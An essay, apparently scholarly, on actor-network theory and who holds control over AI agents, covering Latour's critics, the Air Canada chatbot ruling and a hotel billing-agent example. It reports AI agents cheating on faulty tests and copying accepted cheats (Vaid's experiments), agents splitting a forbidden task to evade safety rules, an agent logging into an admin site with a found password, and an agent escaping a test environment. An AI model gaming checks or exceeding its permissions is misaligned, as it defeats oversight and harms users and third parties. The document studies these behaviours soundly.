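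The historical comparison fits the models in Lee's fieldwork well, since they classify images or predict outcomes after people have set up the problem. It is weaker for AI agents that plan and run a series of experiments, because the tables that nineteenth-century statisticians used could not generate the next question. Lee also built some of his scenes from several conversations and disguised the laboratories to keep his promise of anonymity, which makes it hard to check how common each style is. He doesn't say whose view prevails when scientists disagree about how much to leave to the machine, although whoever pays for the equipment presumably has a lot of influence.

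### Crimes without a criminal

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses actor-network theory to argue that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool that people use to commit or study crimes. He is interested in systems of AI agents that interact without a person in between. He borrows generalised symmetry from the theory, along with the idea that nonhumans transform what people intend. On this view, a harmful outcome can come from the whole network even if no participant planned it.

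He draws on cases that other researchers had collected. Pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high together, though their owners hadn't told them to collude. In 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another contributed to a stock market crash of about a trillion dollars. In an experiment, AI agents with different abilities got round their safety rules by splitting a forbidden programming task into parts. Together they produced something that none of them could have produced alone, and inspecting each agent separately would not have revealed this.

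Campedelli proposes that AI agency has a computational side (the capacity to make and carry out plans), a social side (the capacity to affect others) and a legal side. The legal side is mostly a problem so far, because AI systems have no legal personality, and as they become more independent it gets harder to trace a harm back to a user, owner or programmer, which he calls the "liability gap".

Campedelli's argument relies on actor-network theory less than he suggests. Under generalised symmetry, a petrol station's price sign is as much an actant as the pricing algorithm. To single out the algorithm, he needs a definition of agency based on interaction, autonomy and adaptability, which he takes from philosophers and not from Latour. His account of the cases also doesn't go beyond the network to the people who installed each pricing program and could have switched it off. A competition authority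 would want to know whether the owners noticed that their margins had risen and left the program running. Answering that question wouldn't close the liability gap in every case, but it would make the gap smaller than a description of algorithms colluding among themselves suggests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers can test Campedelli's claim that conduct depends on connections by changing a single connection between AI agents and keeping everything else the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. He preregistered each experiment, fixing the design, sample size and predictions in writing before running it.

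Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks, such as writing code that returns whatever answer the test expects, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the test therefore meant cheating. Among agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Once the file showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated. When the file showed only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. In the first round, while the file was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that saw this sentence while working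 alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

The label mattered as well as the code. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives permission and demonstrates a method that works, while a rejected one still demonstrates the method. In actor-network terms, the label is a mediator because the same code has a different effect depending on how it is labelled.

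Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid didn't assign most of those neighbours' behaviour, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments with the file. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

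Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the file showed it as accepted.

An evaluator who tested only the main model would have reported a 7 per cent cheating rate and missed nearly all of this. A pure network account would miss differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheat in the same kind of file and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An agent's own tendencies therefore matter as much as its connections. Vaid ran 14 of the experiments on a single OpenAI model, planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the size of these effects in companies' own systems is unknown.

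Vaid's design also makes it unusually clear who held control. Agents passed the cheating along, but whoever wrote the acceptance sentence and the automatic check could have prevented much of it. He recommends that developers label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and give honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance.

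## Do such descriptions clarify or obscure who holds control?

Vaid knew who controlled the cheating in his experiments because he had designed them himself. Someone investigating an accident or studying a company from outside has to find this out. Since the early 1990s, critics have argued that actor-network theory is little help here, and may even hide the people in charge among doors, scallops and software. They are partly right, because a list of everything that made a difference doesn't show who was in control. But making the list often shows that the obvious candidate is the wrong one, or only one of several.

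### Winner's empty box

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made this criticism in his 1993 article *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*. A short online summary of the same name by STS Infrastructures explains that he agreed with sociologists that society shapes technology, but objected that they described what a technology was and how it worked and left out its consequences for the people who live with it. His main target was a school that explains a design by the social groups that argued over it, but he also criticized Latour and Callon.

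Winner also asked about groups that never joined the argument, because others kept them out or because they had no voice. A sociologist who follows only the participants will miss these groups. In Latour's example of the door, the people carrying packages had no say in the choice of a piston, but Latour could describe their trouble because he looked at the door in use. He would probably have missed them if he had followed only the people who bought it.

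Winner's most famous example, from 1980, was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Others have since disputed the story, partly because the parkways banned buses anyway. Latour objected for a different reason. *Bruno Latour* (2022), an article in the Italian architecture magazine *Domus*, quotes his view that reading discrimination into a bridge "is not doing politics". He argued that if the bridge merely carries out a domination that already existed, it does nothing of its own, and we are back to thinking of technology as neutral. He wanted to account for a design's unexpected consequences and for how its durability affects the original plan.

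Winner's and Latour's accounts of the bridges both help identify who holds control. Winner's emphasizes that somebody chose the bridges' height. Latour's draws attention to the period after Moses lost his posts, when a low bridge would still stop a bus whatever anyone had intended. Control then lay with the officials who could raise the bridges or provide a train service, and an account that ended with Moses's motives would leave out their responsibility.

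### The customer who can't eat onions

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star made a related criticism from the position of a customer. In her chapter for Law's 1991 collection, she describes ordering a hamburger without onions at McDonald's because she was allergic to raw or undercooked ones. She was late for a meeting and waited 45 minutes while people around her got their food quickly. The same thing happened some months later. After that she ordered what everyone else ordered and scraped the onions off with a spare plastic knife.

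McDonald's is a very stable network, but Star concludes that such a network is "only stable for some". It caused trouble for her because she can't eat onions, and she did the extra work that kept it running smoothly for everyone else. She says the chain adds salad bars when dieters and Californians become a large enough share of the market, while people like her are too few to matter. So her story does have a controller, the company. Customers who like onions benefit from the standard, but only the company can change it, and it has a reason to do so only when enough customers want the same thing.

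Star thought that Latour and Callon wrote from management's point of view. Latour's Pasteur brings together farmers, statisticians and public health workers, and gets the credit for what they all do. The secretaries, wives and laboratory technicians around such a figure become invisible. She wanted analysts to ask first who benefits. Latour also wrote that the door-closer does its job well provided one puts aside maintenance and the few groups it discriminates against, and Star replied that there is every reason not to put them aside.

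Star fairly reports Latour's answer that describing people and machines in the same terms shows how they mix, and doesn't require anyone to ignore differences in access. The method does allow questions about those differences, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask them. Law, who had ties to both camps, conceded in his introduction that much of the best work in the field was more or less blind to class, race and gender, and that the charge was at least partly just. In the field's defense, he said it was very small. He also thought it had something to offer in return, since it showed that arrangements people take for natural depend on work and materials, and could be otherwise.

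Star's invisible workers matter for control as well as for fairness. Economists had been puzzled that firms bought expensive information technology and their productivity fell. Star argues that the firms' accounts had never included the work of making the old arrangements function, so the disruption of that work looked like an unexplained loss. If an office system runs only because a clerk corrects its mistakes by hand, that clerk can bring it to a halt, so a description that leaves out the clerk is wrong about who holds control.

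### Does a flat description miss the centres of power?

Latour tells researchers to "keep the social flat", meaning they shouldn't place a large structure above the people and things they study. *What has become of critique?*, an article defending critical sociology, replies that the world isn't flat. But it agrees with Latour that calling an institution powerful explains little about how it gets its way, and that it is useful to ask in which building and corridor a "system" or "empire" can be found. It also mentions good research in this spirit, such as Eyal Weizman's on the architecture of the Israeli occupation and Timothy Mitchell's on fossil fuels.

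The article objects that Latour goes on to treat words like "capitalism" and "patriarchy" as worthless. Suppose a sociologist finds, through interviews and statistics, that women in some country earn less than men and suffer more sexual violence, and that the law gives sons a larger inheritance than daughters. The word "patriarchy" describes this real pattern, even though she hasn't discovered a hidden being by that name. The article also finds a double standard. Callon advises sociologists to study how economists' simplified models help to create markets, rather than denounce the models for being simple. Yet Latour denounces sociologists for simplifying, although a symmetrical approach would treat both professions alike.

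Latour had partly conceded this in *Reassembling the Social*. He calls the ordinary vocabulary of sociology indispensable in most situations, as shorthand for whatever people have already assembled, and says that abandoning it would be "silly as well as pedantic". The disagreement is therefore mostly about when the shorthand stops being safe to use.

For finding out who holds control, flatness seems to me less of a problem than omission.

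A flat account of the European Central Bank could list the members of its Governing Council, their meeting room, the models on their screens and a junior economist's memo. It could also state that the council's decisions bind the national central banks, while the memo has no binding force. Readers could then see where control lies, and the account would still be flat because it needs no separate level called "structure".

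### Description first, judgement afterwards

In *Technology is Society Made Durable*, Latour (1991) answered the charge that his approach was apolitical by arguing that analysts can judge a network without stepping outside it. But they must describe the network that supports an innovation before they decide that the innovation is dangerous, absurd or immoral. Domination comes at the end of this work because it is an effect to be explained, like Eastman's hold over amateur photographers. Latour added that description doesn't make all networks look alike, since analysts can trace the many small differences between them.

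He was right about the order of explanation, which is also useful in practice. Someone who knows which patents, shops and factories kept customers tied to Eastman, and not only that Eastman dominated the market, knows where a competitor or a court could have intervened.

Some of the judging happens during the description. Latour's 36 versions of the Kodak story include machines for coating plates and a production line, but no workers who ran them, perhaps because Jenkins's history, on which he relied, contains little about them. A reader who waits for the finished description before asking who could have stopped production will not think of a strike. Latour says that the explanation emerges once a description is "saturated", and that if something is missing, the description isn't complete. He doesn't offer a way to notice what is missing. Winner's question about excluded groups and Star's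 about who benefits both help with this, so they belong at the start of the work.

Aligned accounts are also hard to interpret. Latour observes that when everyone's account of themselves matches what others expect of them, the result looks like domination. It could also be contentment. A hotel guest who hands in the key only because it is heavy and one who hands it in gladly may give the same account at the desk, so an analyst has to find out what would happen to a guest who refused.

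By 2004 Latour was worried that criticism was being misused. In *Why has critique run out of steam*, he quoted the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who saw that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his side and recommended making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Talk of how people construct facts had always risked helping someone in Luntz's position. Talk of distributed agency carries a similar risk, since a company that wants to avoid blame can truthfully point out that many parties contributed.

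Mladenović and Prodanović (2026), in *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power*, want to extend actor-network theory rather than abandon it. They praise it for showing that small changes in relations can have large effects, as when Pasteur's work on microbes changed medicine and public health, which they find encouraging for anyone who wants to change society. But they find that it neglects how long some inequalities last. Their main example is modern finance, in which banks, laws, digital technology and multinational companies support one another so closely that any of them is hard to change. Researchers can use the theory to trace these connections, they write, but it offers no way to break them and does not address which agents benefit when a network survives.

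Critics also worry about who would speak for nonhumans in Latour's "parliament of things", his proposal that politics should represent rivers, climates and technologies as well as people. Scientists, engineers or activists would have to speak for the river, and they may disagree. Those with laboratories, money and access to the media are likely to prevail. This is Callon's problem of the spokesman again, except that in his study the larvae's failure to anchor could discredit the people who spoke for them.

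Mladenović and Prodanović propose adding ideas from political economy, feminism and the study of colonialism. These ideas would help a researcher decide what to look for, such as who owns the banks and who has historically been refused loans, but they wouldn't settle who could change a particular decision. To find out who can unfreeze a customer's account, for example, the researcher would still have to read the bank's rules and check whose instructions the software accepts.

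### When calling something an agent protects a company

The sociologist Monica Casper argued in 1994 that deciding who or what counts as an agent is a political act. Her example was fetal surgery, where treating the fetus as a patient with its own interests could push the pregnant woman into the background. She warned that attributing agency to nonhumans, as actor-network theorists often do, might deflect attention from the people who are accountable.

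Defenders of actor-network theory usually say that calling something an actant means only that it makes a difference, which implies nothing about blame. Law made this point when he called the approach an analytical stance. But Latour went further when he wrote that the man and the gun share responsibility for the shooting. A reader could fairly conclude that this makes the man less responsible.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, apply Casper's warning to AI. They object equally to philosophers who locate agency in an individual's intentions and to actor-network theorists, who they say fail to address power and accountability and leave the categories "human" and "nonhuman" largely unexamined. They treat agency as something people attribute to one another in particular situations. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask how much agency a model has, and more useful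 to ask when people start to treat it as an agent. They mention an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others didn't.

Timaite and Castelle compared definitions of agency in influential AI publications from the mid-1990s onwards, using a grid adapted from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Half of the grid covers flexibility, which means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and foreseeing how others will react. The other half covers accountability, which means that others may praise or blame the agent, and that it has a right to act and has duties. All six definitions they tabulate from the 1990s include control and design. Five place agency in the individual and leave out accountability. In the sixth, Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on multi-agent systems, held that autonomy depends on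 an agent's relations with others, including the expectation that it will return a favour.

They find the same habit in recent work, such as a 2023 OpenAI paper that calls "agenticness" a potentially helpful property. They are also sceptical of experiments on whether models deceive people, arguing that a researcher who tells a model that it wants to achieve something has already treated it as an agent with obligations. It is then no surprise, in their view, when the researcher finds an agent. They compare such researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a people of central Africa, who used divination to uncover the hidden agent behind an event.

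That objection is fair for experiments that give a model a motive to lie. It doesn't explain Vaid's results, because his instructions forbade cheating and nearly all the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated anyway, a rate that would be the same whatever we called them.

Timaite and Castelle's practical concern is "agency washing", in which companies could shift blame for failures onto AI models if the public or the law came to regard the models as agents in their own right. They think full legal personhood for AI is unlikely soon, and prefer a system of licences. They note that California has already granted and then revoked permission for driverless cars to operate within set limits, alongside rules on insurance. They expect talk of AI agency to make sense only once people or the law consistently hold such systems to account. As a test, they suggest users ask whether they would blame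 their AI agent for a failure, whether it could really answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return.

Gift exchange is a good test of social standing but a poor test of what a program can do. Nobody would exchange gifts with the hotel manager's key agent, but it can still add 200 euros to a bill. Timaite and Castelle define agency to include accountability, which makes it awkward to say that a program acts while a company is accountable for it. Yet under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that a worker does on the job, even though the worker acted. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite legal scholars who would extend this rule to AI agents, which have no money to pay damages.

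Their warning also applies to formal measures. When Song and colleagues' agent found a password on a hidden page and logged in to a shop's administration site, its effective empowerment rose. The score was assigned to the agent and did not show that the researchers had put the password there.

### The case for a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They note that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement. They argue that regulators overlook the power these systems exercise because they keep forcing AI into older categories such as products, platforms or infrastructure. They don't claim that AI is conscious or a person. They argue that states and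 companies aren't human beings either, and that we treat both as actors because of their position and effects.

This usefully draws attention to effects that no employee chose. If a lending model turns down a whole district, an inquiry that looks only for a biased loan officer will find nobody. The comparison with companies is weaker on control. A company can own property, pay a fine and be dissolved by a court, whereas the lending model belongs to a bank that can change the model's approval threshold at any time. Listing the model and the bank as separate actors could help if the list also recorded this ownership. Otherwise, the bank could use the list as the excuse that Timaite and Castelle fear.

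### Whom people blame

Experiments give some support to that fear but also complicate it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues started from an AI-generated portrait that had sold at Christie's for $432,000. They described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how humanlike the system seemed, and with it how participants divided responsibility. Those who saw the AI as more humanlike tended to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist behind the system.

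In 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested how people assign blame for harm. In one study, about 350 people read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertilizer. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more participants shifted blame to it from its human user. In another, about 500 people judged a human, a company or a robot that knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. They blamed all three to a similar degree, except that, oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Timaite and Castelle cite this work as a sign that, once someone gets hurt, people look for a human to hold accountable.

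These experiments show that wording and apparent intelligence can shift a first reaction, but the participants read short invented stories and had nothing at stake. The experiments did not test whether the shift would survive a trial, in which lawyers spend days on who approved what.

### A chatbot before a tribunal

Air Canada tried something close to agency washing, without success. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the journey. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

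In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

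Air Canada hadn't told Rivers how the chatbot worked, and he reached this result without knowing. He also didn't need to decide whether it was an agent. It was enough that the airline had put the chatbot on its site and could have checked what it told people. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and a program that answers questions about fares is a simple case.

AI agents that act outside their instructions are a harder case. If an agent escapes a test environment and hacks another company's system without its developer asking for that, "the company did it" is a less complete account than it was in the Air Canada chatbot case. But the developer built the test environment and decided when to run the agent in it. An investigator can ask about those choices while accepting that the agent found its own way out.

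### What a description needs in order to name a controller

The question of who controls the hotel's key agent has no answer until someone specifies an outcome and a time. When the family took its room key to dinner and came back to a 200-euro charge, several parties could have made a difference, at different times.

| Party | Before the charge | After the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Key agent | Send another reminder, or do nothing | Refund it, if its permissions allow |
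| Hotel manager | Set a limit on charges, or require approval | Cancel the charge and switch off the agent |
| Supplier of the billing system | Block charges that a guest hasn't agreed to | Little, unless the contract allows reversals |
| Developer of the language model | Train the model to ask before charging anyone | Improve the model for future guests |
| Family | Leave the key at the desk | Dispute the charge |

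An actor-network description would supply most of the rows, including the billing system, which a search for one responsible agent might overlook. The billing system is an obligatory passage point because every charge must go through it to reach a guest. The two columns of options come from formal AI measures of power, which concern what an agent could do if it acted differently. A row without options can still matter. If a fixed rule in the billing system had doubled every charge, the writer would need to include both the rule and who could rewrite it, as with the interlock on the warehouse gate.

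Listing each party's formal options isn't enough to show who held control. The manager could set a limit only if he knew that the agent was able to add charges and he could find the setting. Vasquez had the option of watching the road for hours, but any fair account of her control should include the NTSB's evidence on how badly people do that. So a description should record what each party knew, how hard the option was to use, and the evidence, such as a contract, a log or the result of trying the switch.

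The cost of the charge and the blame each need their own entry. The cost falls on the family, which had the least say over the agent's methods. Other guests may blame the receptionist, who had no access to the agent's settings, a mismatch that Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes. Using one word such as "responsible" for control, cost and blame would hide such mismatches.

More than one party may hold control. The manager and the billing supplier could each have prevented the charge alone, and the supplier's power to do so doesn't reduce the manager's. The agent chose the charge, but if the off switch works, the manager could overrule the agent and not the other way round. He can test the switch by using it while a guest is out with a key.
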